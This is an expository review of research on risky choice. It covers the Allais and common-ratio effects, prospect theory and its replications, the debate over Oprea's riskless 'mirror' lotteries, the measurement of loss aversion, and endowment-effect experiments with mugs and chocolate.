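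Experimenters can reverse the paradox by changing the odds. In Allais's problem, moving from the sure sum (A) to the gamble (B) takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and adds 10 to the top prize and 1 to winning nothing. In a 2013 experiment, Blavatskyy added 25 points to each. Only 4% of participants showed the usual pattern, while 44% showed the reverse, choosing the gamble over the sure sum in the first choice and the safer option in the second.

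How often people show the common-ratio effect depends most on the factor used to scale down the probabilities. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that multiplying them by 0.01 instead of 0.25 raises the share of people showing the usual pattern by about 13 percentage points. The pattern is also more common when the middle prize is close to the top one and when experimenters state the odds directly instead of presenting a compound lottery.

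These reviews are a problem for theories that predict violations in only one direction, but they don't show that people follow expected utility, because the reverse pattern also violates independence. The counts also don't show how often people would violate the axiom in ordinary life, because researchers chose many of the designs to resemble Allais's.

### Can noise create a common-ratio effect?

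Scaling down the probabilities brings the two options closer in expected utility, which makes mistakes more likely. Graham Loomes pointed out in 2005 that this alone could produce a common-ratio effect. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the certain 3,000 to the 80% chance of 4,000, with a difference in expected utility of 2. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the difference to 0.5. If random errors stay the same size, the logit model implies that people choose the safer option 88% of the time in the first choice but only 62% in the second. If the errors in the two choices are independent, 33% of people will show the common-ratio pattern and 7% the reverse, though all of them prefer the safer option both times.

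In this example, most people still choose the safer option in the second pair, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's respondents. But noise can also change the majority choice if people differ in their preferences. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, develop this criticism, and their appendix contains an example that works as follows for 300 people:

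- 200 people prefer the safer option in both choices. All of them choose it in the first, but the second is so close that they answer at random, and only 100 choose it.
- 100 people prefer the riskier option in both choices and never make a mistake.

Two-thirds of the group therefore choose the safer option in the first pair and only one-third in the second, although everyone's underlying preferences obey independence.

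This kind of noise can't explain every violation. If scaling down makes both types of people more error-prone, the share choosing the safer option can fall by at most half. In Kahneman and Tversky's study it fell from 80% to 35%, slightly more than half, though with 95 respondents the excess could be chance. Errors of a constant size can't explain Allais's original paradox. The difference in expected utility between the options is 0.11 u(100) − 0.10 u(500) in both choices, so people should make mistakes equally often in each.

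McGranaghan and colleagues proposed replacing the choices with paired valuations. A participant states the certain sum she finds as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and the sum x that would make a 25% chance of x as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility, both sums have a utility of 0.80 u(4,000), so they should be equal. If she says 2,800 and then 3,400, she has a common-ratio preference, because she would take a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 but would prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Errors should raise some valuations and lower others, and so roughly cancel across many people.

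An online experiment with 900 participants found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference in their valuations. Some participants showed the common-ratio effect when making paired choices even though their valuations showed no matching preference. Individuals differed considerably, however, and those whose valuations did show a common-ratio preference were more likely to show the effect in their choices.

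Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that comparing average valuations is biased unless people are exactly risk neutral. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last, an upward error in utility changes the stated sum by more than a downward error of the same size. This raises the average, especially in the scaled-down task, where the errors are larger. But the appendix by McGranaghan and colleagues shows that in that case the bias would make a common-ratio preference appear where none exists, so it doesn't explain well why they failed to find one. Preference reversals raise a greater difficulty, because they show that people weigh money and odds differently when they state a sum than when they choose. The absence of a common-ratio effect in valuations therefore doesn't prove that the effect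 in choices is only noise.

The dispute also depends on what the noise consists of. In the examples above, people have fixed tastes and make errors in comparing gambles. But a person's tastes may instead vary from one moment to the next while always being consistent with expected utility. She then picks the safer option whenever her current value of u(3,000) ÷ u(4,000) is above 0.8, so she is equally likely to pick it in both choices. Under this model, a gap between the two choice rates does count as evidence against expected utility.

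Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test that works under both models. It checks whether the option a person chooses more than half the time changes from the first pair to the second. It finds the usual effect in 41% of the 143 designs and the reverse in 7%. Most of these data come from groups rather than from one person choosing repeatedly, so a mixed group like the 300 people above could still give a misleading result. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that if theorists may assume any pattern of noise, the test has little power to detect real violations. In the data from the 900 participants, which covered a wider range of prizes and odds, their test finds the usual effect and its reverse at a rate of 10% each.

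Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, used a method that separates preferences from noise with weaker assumptions about either. In new experimental data, they found genuine preferences of both kinds that Allais described. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since studied both kinds over a wide range of prizes and odds. They too report systematic departures from expected utility, but none of the leading alternative theories can explain the patterns they found.

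## What does prospect theory claim, and does it hold up?

Prospect theory is the best-known attempt to explain choices that violate expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. On their account, people still multiply the value of each outcome by a weight and add up the results, but they value gains and losses instead of total wealth, and the weights differ from the stated probabilities.

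### Values and weights

Gains and losses need a starting level, called the reference point, which is often what a person has now. The value function then assigns a value to each gain or loss. It flattens as the amounts grow, because the difference between $100 and $200 seems larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is loss aversion. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function from the answers of 25 graduate students. With the median estimates, it is:

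v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The 2.25 is λ, the strength of loss aversion, and later estimates of it vary a good deal. The other part of the theory is the probability weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, w(p) would equal p. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 10% chance 0.186, a 50% chance 0.421 and a 90% chance 0.712. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that the curve arises because people notice changes in probability most near impossibility and certainty. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) proposes that it arises because the mind makes its best estimate of a probability from a noisy signal.

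These weights can produce the common-ratio effect. Under the value function, 3,000 is worth 0.78 times as much as 4,000, so people should accept a lower chance of winning the larger prize only if the probability weight falls to no less than 0.78 times its original value. Moving from certainty to an 80% chance multiplies the weight by 0.61, so they choose the certain 3,000. Moving from a 25% chance to a 20% chance multiplies it by 0.90, so they choose the chance at 4,000.

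### The cumulative version

In the 1979 version, each outcome's weight depended only on its own probability, which gives absurd results when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has ten equally likely prizes, all between $99 and $100. If each 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, the weights add up to 1.86 and the gamble is worth about $200. Kahneman and Tversky avoided such cases by limiting the theory to gambles with at most two non-zero outcomes and by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options before evaluating the rest.

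The 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. For gains, the weight on an outcome is:

w(chance of getting at least this much) − w(chance of getting more)

For example, suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of $100, an 80% chance of $50 and a 10% chance of nothing. The weight on $100 is w(0.1) = 0.186. The weight on $50 is w(0.9) − w(0.1) = 0.525, and the remaining 0.288 goes to winning nothing. The weights now add up to 1 (apart from rounding), and the best and worst outcomes each get more weight than their 10% probabilities. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome instead.

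Now suppose someone offers a woman a coin toss in which she wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails. Its expected value is $25. Under the 1992 parameters, she values it as follows:

- The gain is worth 100^0.88 = 57.5, and its weight is 0.421, which makes 24.2.
- The loss is worth −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4, and its weight is 0.454, which makes −31.9.
- The total is −7.7, so she declines.

She would accept only if the prize were at least $137. Most of her reluctance comes from λ. If λ were 1, the loss would count for −14.2 and she would accept easily.

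### The fourfold pattern

When a gamble has only one non-zero outcome, λ has no effect on the sure amount that a person finds equally good, called the certainty equivalent. For a probability p of winning or losing $25, the certainty equivalent is $25 × w(p)^(1/0.88). The 1992 parameters give these values:

| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeking |
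| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 | Averse |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 | Averse |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 | Seeking |

This is the fourfold pattern, and it would explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The curve of the value function alone would make people risk averse with gains and risk seeking with losses, but at low probabilities the extra weight is large enough to reverse both attitudes. With these parameters, the reversal for gains happens below a probability of about 24%.

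### Where is the reference point?

The coin toss above can arise from a different offer. Suppose the woman can have $50 for certain, or toss a coin for $150 or nothing. If she counts from what she had before the offer, the sure $50 is worth 31.3 and the toss is worth 0.421 × 150^0.88 = 34.6, so she tosses the coin. If she already thinks of the $50 as hers, the toss means winning another $100 or losing $50, which is the gamble she turned down, so she keeps the $50. Unless something fixes the reference point in advance, the theory allows either choice, and a theorist can explain whichever one she makes by picking the reference point afterwards.

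In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected. In their model, an employee who expected a $1,000 bonus and gets $800 experiences a $200 loss, even though she is richer than last month. If she was unsure what to expect, she compares the result with each possibility, weighted by its probability. Suppose she thought she had an even chance of $0 or $100, receives $50, and counts losses double. Compared with $0, she gains $50, which contributes $25 after weighting. Compared with $100, she loses $50, which counts as $100 and contributes −$50. The total is −$25, which is added to the ordinary value of having $50.

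In this model, a person can only expect to do what she would actually do given that expectation. Suppose a man values a pair of shoes at $100 and again counts losses double. If he expects to buy them, going home without them feels like a loss, and he'll pay up to $150. If he expects not to buy them, paying feels like a loss, and he'll pay at most $67. At any price in between, either plan is self-fulfilling. Kőszegi and Rabin assume he picks the plan that is better overall, which here means buying whenever the price is below $100. Their answer makes the theory testable, but only where researchers can observe or control what people expect.

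### Do the original results replicate?

In 2020, researchers repeated 17 of the 20 problems from the 1979 article with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the sums of money. The pooled results matched the original for 16 of the 17 problems (94%). Within individual countries, 81% of the tests gave a significant result in the original direction. However, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

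The results were weakest for the reflection effect, in which people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses. The team made 13 comparisons between pairs of problems, and ten replicated in every country. The other three all tested the reflection effect, and one replicated in only 16% of the countries. In that comparison, people had no clear preference with either gains or losses, so there was little to reverse. Still, the fourfold pattern depends on this reversal, so the replication supports that pattern less firmly than it supports the certainty effect.

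The team also calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of answers, compared with about 44% for expected utility. But random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time, because a pair of two-option problems has four possible combinations of answers and the team counted three of them as consistent with the theory. A more informative comparison is that 47% of the pairs fitted only prospect theory while 9% fitted neither theory, since random answers would have made those two shares equal.

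This is strong evidence that Kahneman and Tversky reported real patterns, and few famous findings in psychology have done as well. It's much weaker evidence for their explanation, because other theories can produce the same majority answers. Kahneman and Tversky had also picked these problems to show the effects, and Blavatskyy found that changing the odds can reverse the Allais pattern. Testing the explanation requires new problems for which prospect theory and its rivals imply different answers.

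### Tests of the theory's parts

In 2020, Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger tested the main idea of cumulative prospect theory, that an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Suppose a gamble offers a 40% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where Z is the smallest prize. If X is larger than Y, the weight on Y is w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.164. If X falls just below Y, Y becomes the best outcome and its weight jumps to w(0.3) = 0.318. The weight on Z is 0.466 in both cases.

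Bernheim and Sprenger increased prize Y slightly and measured how large a cut in prize Z would cancel the benefit. Under the 1992 parameters, a $5 increase in Y should offset a cut of about $1.80 when Y is the middle prize and about $3.40 when it is the best. They found no sign that Y's rank affected the size of the cut. Standard estimates of the theory implied changes in the cut roughly ten times as large as any they observed.

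Bernheim and Sprenger ruled out another explanation for those results, that people weight probabilities almost correctly, by varying the probabilities instead of the ranks. The 1979 version also did poorly, because people did not make the absurd choices it implies for gambles with many similar outcomes. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike complicated gambles, which would offset the extra weight on each small chance. If they are right, the 1992 formulas still describe simple gambles well but wrongly explain choices when there are three or more outcomes.

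In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, collecting people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems, and used machine learning to look for better theories. For both expected utility theory and prospect theory, they kept the rule for combining values and weights but let a neural network learn the shapes of the functions from the data. Prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility theory did. Networks that didn't have to follow either rule predicted them better still, so people's choices contained regularities that prospect theory missed.

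The best theory they found that people could still interpret combined two value functions and two weighting functions in a mixture that depended on the gambles on offer. The value of a gamble could therefore depend on the alternative, which violates context independence. Flexible theories usually fit better, and counting parameters isn't enough to measure flexibility. *Theory as data compression* (2026) points out that models with equal numbers of parameters can allow very different ranges of choices. Testing on problems that the networks had not seen during training gives some protection against favoring a theory just because it is flexible.

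### The same patterns without risk

Prospect theory describes how people respond to risky options, but some of its patterns may have little to do with risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described each gamble as 100 boxes of money, such as 90 holding $25 each and 10 holding nothing. In the lottery, a participant received the contents of one random box. In what Oprea called the deterministic mirror, she received the average of all the boxes, which in this example was $22.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at less than $22.50 was a mistake, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

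In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued twelve lotteries and their mirrors. They chose repeatedly between the boxes and a sure sum that rose in steps of $1, and the point where they switched gave their valuation. The fourfold pattern appeared in both tasks and was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

The test of loss aversion had participants choose between nothing and a lottery with an even chance of losing $10 or winning a prize, whose size varied. The lottery's mirror pays half the difference between the prize and $10, so participants cannot lose money if the prize is at least $10. They still required a prize above $10 to accept the mirror, and this apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

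People who showed the patterns strongly with lotteries tended to show them strongly with mirrors too (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed them with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that policy makers shouldn't treat them as what people want. The results were weaker among students playing for five times the stakes. Their fourfold pattern was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and their loss aversion was 54% as strong.

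Another of his results bears on procedure invariance. Replacing the list of choices with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it changed them in nearly the same way for lotteries and mirrors. This suggests that the elicitation method helped create the valuations even when people could find the right answer by arithmetic.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

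Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that many participants had been confused. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about an example lottery before valuing the lotteries, and four about its mirror before valuing the mirrors. In all, 75% of participants got at least one question wrong. The median valuations of the other 25% followed prospect theory for lotteries but equalled the expected value for mirrors.

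Confusion also showed in the valuations. Among Oprea's participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance, compared with only about 3% in earlier studies. The rate was 12.4% even among participants who had answered every question correctly.

Careless answers could by themselves produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose 70% of people value every mirror correctly and 30% pick a random point on a list from $0 to $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the mean valuation is $5.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $19.50 for one worth $22.50. Overvaluing the first mirror looks like risk seeking with an unlikely gain, and undervaluing the second looks like risk aversion with a likely one. The median valuations are still $2.50 and $22.50.

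In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objected that the critics' conclusion depended on using medians. Among participants with no wrong answers, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from expected value in every task, in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries. About three-quarters of the errors went in that direction, and people's errors with mirrors still predicted their behaviour with lotteries.

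Oprea also denied that the wrong answers showed lasting confusion. The software corrected participants until they got each question right, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half as they went. The people with the most wrong answers showed stronger prospect-theory patterns with lotteries as well as mirrors. If they had only mistaken mirrors for lotteries, that should not have affected how they valued lotteries. He thinks wrong answers mostly measured how little effort people made.

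Oprea's evidence about means and the direction of errors settles little, because carelessness would produce both. Someone who answers at random on a list from $0 to $25 will overvalue a 10% share of $25 nine times in ten. Careless people are also likely to be careless in both tasks, which could explain the correlation between them. The summary of the revised reanalysis, which Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, also attributes the correlation to noise. Oprea largely accepts this account of the errors. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he wrote that what his critics call measurement error is what the mirrors were designed to measure.

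Researchers still disagree about how much the same error affected earlier research on prospect theory. The gap between 21% and 3% suggests that the error was much less common there. Most participants who gave no wrong answers treated lotteries differently from mirrors, which also supports the critics. But these participants may have been unusually careful, so their choices don't show why everyone else behaved as they did.

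### Would it count against the theory?

*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepts that people can value riskless mirrors in this way, but argues that this supports prospect theory, whereas many readers took it as evidence against the theory. Kahneman and Tversky never said that the patterns were rational, and wrote in 1979 that they must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also didn't limit the patterns to choices involving risk. They based the value function on general features of perception, such as the way people judge temperature relative to what they are used to.

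Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that serves a person's own welfare, while economists usually mean whatever ranking the person's choices reveal. His claim that the patterns aren't true preferences contradicts prospect theory only if "preference" has the economists' usual meaning. In his reply to the blog, he said he was supporting one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory, that it describes mental shortcuts rather than tastes. Wakker adds that a theory of people's errors is useful for welfare policy, because researchers can use it to correct for those errors and estimate what people want.

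Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) reports that 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25, an even higher rate of incoherence than Simonsohn and his colleagues found. Those who passed this test valued mirrors much closer to their expected value.

Researchers can avoid the problem with lists by asking people to choose between a gamble and a sum equal to its expected value. Random answers would then push the results towards an even split, not the fourfold pattern. Oprea cites a 2023 study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made such choices almost identically for mirrors and lotteries. But Wu found a large difference in 2025, according to Data Colada. His participants took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. Even so, only about half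 of them took the lottery with a 10% chance of winning, which is weak evidence of risk seeking.

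## Do losses weigh more than gains, and does owning a thing raise its price?

Prospect theory uses loss aversion to explain why people turn down coin tosses that favour them, like the woman who refused a chance to win $100 or lose $50. It also uses loss aversion to explain why owners often ask more for an object than other people would pay for it. Researchers usually estimate λ, the strength of loss aversion, from people's choices about coin tosses. They disagree about how large λ is and about whether loss aversion explains the owners' higher prices.

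### How λ is measured

A researcher can estimate λ only from mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss, because λ cancels out when every outcome is a loss. Suppose a man rejects an even chance of winning or losing $100. If he values money in proportion to the amount and weights both probabilities equally, his refusal implies that λ is greater than 1. To measure λ, the researcher raises the prize until the man is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the gamble. If that happens at $180, his λ is 180 ÷ 100 = 1.8.

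Other models turn the same answers into a different λ. Under prospect theory, it is:

λ = (weight on winning ÷ weight on losing) × (180^0.88 ÷ 100^0.88)

The curved value function alone reduces his λ from 1.80 to 1.68. The 1992 weights for a 50% chance reduce it further, to (0.421 ÷ 0.454) × 1.68 = 1.56. A worse problem is that λ depends on the unit of money when gains and losses have different exponents. With equal weights and exponents of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, his λ is 1.01 if the amounts are in dollars and 0.64 if they are in cents.

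The range of stakes matters as well. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, criticise the fixed lists of bets that many experimenters use. On one such list, every bet offers an even chance of winning $100 or losing a set amount, which is $10, $25, $50 or $100. The researcher calculates λ by dividing $100 by the smallest loss a person refuses. A woman who accepts the $25 loss but refuses the $50 one gets a λ of 2, though anything from 2 to 4 would fit her answers. People who stopped at random points on the list would have an average λ of 3.47, because the list leaves much more room for values above 1 than below it.

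People may also judge a loss by its rank on the list. Suppose a man always accepts the two smallest losses on a list, whatever the amounts. His λ is 2 on the list above but 1 on a list with losses of $25, $50, $100, $150 and $175.

### Two averages

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, found an average λ close to 2. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower average.

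| | Brown and colleagues | Walasek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Any article with an estimate of λ, including studies of share prices, game shows and travel | Published experiments with mixed gambles and available raw data |
| Size | 607 estimates, 150 articles | 19 estimates, 17 articles |
| Source of λ | The original researchers' estimates | New estimates from the raw data, using one model |
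| Average λ | 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102) | 1.31 (lower limit 1.1) |

The two analyses cover different studies and calculate λ differently, so we can't tell from the averages alone how much each difference contributes to the gap between them. Using one model for every dataset removes the effect of the original researchers' modelling choices. But Walasek and colleagues had few studies left, partly because they excluded experiments in which each question depended on earlier answers, as in the $180 example. Only six of their 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

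The larger collection mixes different kinds of average. Some researchers estimate a λ for each participant and report the mean, which a few very high values can inflate. Even without extreme values, a person who gives losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2) and one who does the reverse (λ = 0.5) have a mean λ of 1.25, although their attitudes are opposite. In a 2021 working paper with the same title, Brown and colleagues identified 85 cases where researchers had reported both the mean λ and the median participant's λ. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Across the whole collection, the median estimate was 1.69.

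Publication bias may have raised the average too. Unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower than published ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The most precise estimates also tended to be closer to 1. This pattern would appear if the true λ were near 1 and journals published imprecise results only when they were high. Brown and colleagues prefer a mechanical explanation, that low estimates tend to have small standard errors because λ can't fall below zero. They regard 1.7 as a lower bound for the average.

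Nearly 94% of the reported estimates were above 1, but they describe groups, and a group's average can be high even if many of its members have a λ below 1. Jonathan Chapman, Erik Snowberg, Stephanie Wang and Colin Camerer surveyed the US population and found many such people, whom they call loss tolerant. Brown and colleagues found that studies of the general public reported higher values of λ than studies of university students. These findings could both be true, since a minority with very high values can raise an average, but in that case a λ of 2 would describe a typical person poorly.

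### Does loss aversion disappear when the stakes are small?

If λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, is constant, someone who refuses a coin toss to win or lose $100 should also refuse one for $6. Expected utility theory implies that he should be nearly indifferent to the $6 bet, because a utility curve is almost straight over small amounts. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that people don't reliably give small losses extra weight, and that in some settings they give more weight to gains.

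Kellen Mrkva and three co-authors replied in 2020 that loss aversion was "alive and well". In one of their tasks, people could accept or reject coin tosses that would either win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. The average λ was above 1 in all their studies of bets and investments, and above 2.25 in most. They also argued that some people are more loss averse than others, and found a higher λ among older people.

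Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the lists were responsible. They first repeated the original tasks online with 400 people and got similar results. Only 22.8% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. The average λ was 1.59 when the losses rose steadily down the list and 1.32 when they came in random order, so part of the effect came from the order.

In their next experiment, with 401 people, they kept the random order but changed the losses to run from $4 to $8, which put the $6 bet in the middle. 50.7% of people accepted that bet, and the average λ was 0.92. The wording made a small difference, with an average λ of 1.00 when people accepted or rejected each bet and 0.84 when they chose between the bet and "get 0", which makes refusing seem less like the default. With balanced lists, they found weak loss aversion for losses averaging $40 (λ = 1.16) and stronger loss aversion for losses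 of around $100 (λ = 1.54).

A fixed λ can't explain why more than twice as many people accepted the same $6 bet when the other bets changed. But balanced lists can also bias the estimate, because someone who answers at random, or who accepts the better half of any list, will appear to have a λ of about 1. The $100 result is harder to attribute to the choice of list, because it showed loss aversion even with balanced lists. It is also hard to explain with expected utility theory, since $100 is a small part of most people's wealth.

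### Mugs and chocolate

The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more once one owns it. Loss aversion predicts this if people treat giving up a mug as a loss and getting one as a gain. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested the prediction by setting up classroom markets.

In the first experiment, 44 students at Cornell University began by trading tokens that the experimenters would exchange for cash, with a different stated value for each person. Then every second student received a mug that cost $6 at the university bookstore. Because seating determined who got a mug, owners and non-owners should have valued the mugs about equally on average, so about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands.

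The students traded as many tokens as predicted, 33 in three rounds. Over four rounds of trading mugs, they made only a fifth of the predicted trades, about two per round. The median seller wanted more than twice what the median buyer would pay, and the gap didn't shrink with repetition. The tokens were a useful control, because a habit of haggling or confusion about the rules should have reduced trade in them as well. However, the value of a token was printed on the form, so the students may have found it easier to name an honest price for a token than for a mug.

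In later experiments, the participants named these median prices for a mug:

| Experiment | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | Trades (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (59 people) | $5.75 | none | $2.25 | 6 (14.5) |
| 6 (77 people) | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 (12.5) |
| 7 (117 people) | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 (19) |

Experiment 5 used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure to rule out bluffing. Experiments 6 and 7 added a group of choosers, who chose at each price whether to receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers faced the same outcomes, because both would leave with either a mug or cash, so a difference in wealth can't explain why sellers wanted at least twice as much money as choosers did.

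These figures fit a λ of about 2 for giving up a mug. If buyers also felt their payments as losses, they should have offered about half as much as choosers. Buyers offered nearly as much as choosers in experiment 6, but only 57% as much in experiment 7. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that the effect came mainly from reluctance to sell.

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), Knetsch had already found the effect without using money. He gave 76 students a mug and later offered to swap it for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. Another 87 students received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. A third group of 55 chose between the two.

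| Starting point | Ended with the mug |
|---|---|
| Mug | 89% |
| Neither | 56% |
| Chocolate | 10% |

In a second experiment, students who owned chocolate bars valued them at an average of about $1.83, while students who started with dollar bills valued them at $0.90. Knetsch first checked that the students understood the pricing procedure by having them price a ticket worth $2.50. He stopped the session if more than a quarter of a group got it wrong, which happened in four groups.

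*The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) lists inertia as another possible explanation. Students who liked the mug and the chocolate about equally may have kept whatever they had because they saw no reason to swap. Inertia could affect prices too. If a woman thinks a mug is worth between $3 and $7, she might refuse to sell for less than $7 or to pay more than $3. But choosers have nothing to hold on to, so if inertia explained the gap, they should name a price around the middle of that range. In experiments 6 and 7, their prices were instead much closer to the buyers' than to the sellers'.

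Ownership may also matter because people expect to keep what they own, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's model of reference points. Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, treated a mug and a pen identically except for how likely participants were to end up owning each. They found no evidence that expectations alone could produce Knetsch's result.

### Is the gap between buyers and sellers a misunderstanding?

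Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005) that the gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) might come from people misunderstanding how the experiments worked. They combined the different precautions that earlier experimenters had taken against this. When participants answered anonymously, received extensive training in a modified Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and practised for real money before pricing the mugs, the gap disappeared.

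The practice consisted of 14 rounds of pricing lotteries, and Plott and Zeiler's article didn't analyse the results. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the lottery data contained a significant and persistent gap. When they repeated the experiment, they again found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs. If the procedures had removed a general confusion about buying and selling, it's hard to see why they would have worked only for mugs.

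In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied that the lottery rounds were the training, so nobody had been trained before them. Many of the lottery prices were irrational, and sellers and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about their chances of winning, so they would in effect have been pricing different goods. Plott and Zeiler also said they had never claimed to remove every gap, though they admitted that their abstract could mislead and offered a corrected wording. They were disputing the claim that mug experiments demonstrate loss aversion, and Isoni and colleagues' own mug data support them on that narrower point.

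It is unclear which of the changes closed the gap for mugs. Isoni and colleagues suggested that people who had just won money in the lottery rounds might spend it more freely. They also suggested that the instructions and the placement of the mugs might have made selling seem less like a loss. If so, the procedures would have removed the cause of loss aversion, and the closed gap would not be evidence that earlier sellers were confused. Plott and Zeiler rejected the first explanation as inconsistent with other studies and said that the evidence for the second could be interpreted in other ways.

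The result for mugs is in doubt because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate it and found that the gap remained. With one successful replication and one failure, it's too early to say that training reliably removes the endowment effect.

### Do WTA, WTP and λ go together?

Averages can't show whether a single trait produces both the refused bets and the high selling prices. If one does, people with a high λ in coin tosses should also have the largest gaps between WTA and WTP. Mrkva and his co-authors found a strong correlation between the two. Zeif and Yechiam suggested that it might have come from the similar wording of the two tasks and from some people's habit of looking for the best bargain in both. In their own study with balanced bets, the correlation was weak, and participants showed an endowment effect but no loss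 aversion.

The most people will pay for something (WTP) is barely correlated with the least they will accept to sell it (WTA). Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Willingness-To-Pay and Willingness-To-Accept are Probably Less Correlated than You Think*, using lottery tickets and real incentives in a representative sample of 3,000 US adults. The correlation was slightly negative across the whole sample, although one would expect people who pay more than others for a ticket to also ask more when selling it. It was also small in almost every subgroup, except among people who scored highly on an intelligence test.

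Loss aversion could produce a weak correlation between buying and selling prices if people differ a good deal in λ. A high λ raises the price a person asks for a lottery and, if she experiences payments as losses, lowers the price she offers. That could offset the positive correlation that arises because some people like lotteries more than others. Careless answers would also weaken the correlation, which may be why high scorers on the intelligence test were different. On either explanation, a researcher can't reliably predict a person's selling price from her buying price alone.

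## Does a person have one stable attitude to risk?

If people's buying prices are a poor guide to their selling prices, other measures of the same person may disagree too. Economists and psychologists often speak of a person's risk preference, meaning her general appetite for risk. If people have a stable risk preference, someone who takes more risks than most people in one test should also do so in a different test, and when she repeats the first test years later.

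### Three kinds of measure

Researchers measure risk preference in three main ways:

- **Tasks** ask people to make risky decisions, often for real money. An example is a list of choices between lotteries.
- **Self-ratings** ask how willing people are to take risks, in general or in one area of life such as health or driving.
- **Reports of behaviour** ask how often people do risky things, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the last seven days.

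In one version of Holt and Laury's lottery list, a person makes ten choices between two lotteries. One pays 80 or 70 points, and the other pays 192.5 or 5. The chance of the higher prize is the same in both lotteries and rises from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. The second lottery has the higher expected value once that chance reaches 40%, so someone who switches to it only at 70% is risk averse. In the balloon task, a person pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a little money with each pump. The balloon bursts at a random point, and a person who hasn't stopped by then loses the money earned on it.

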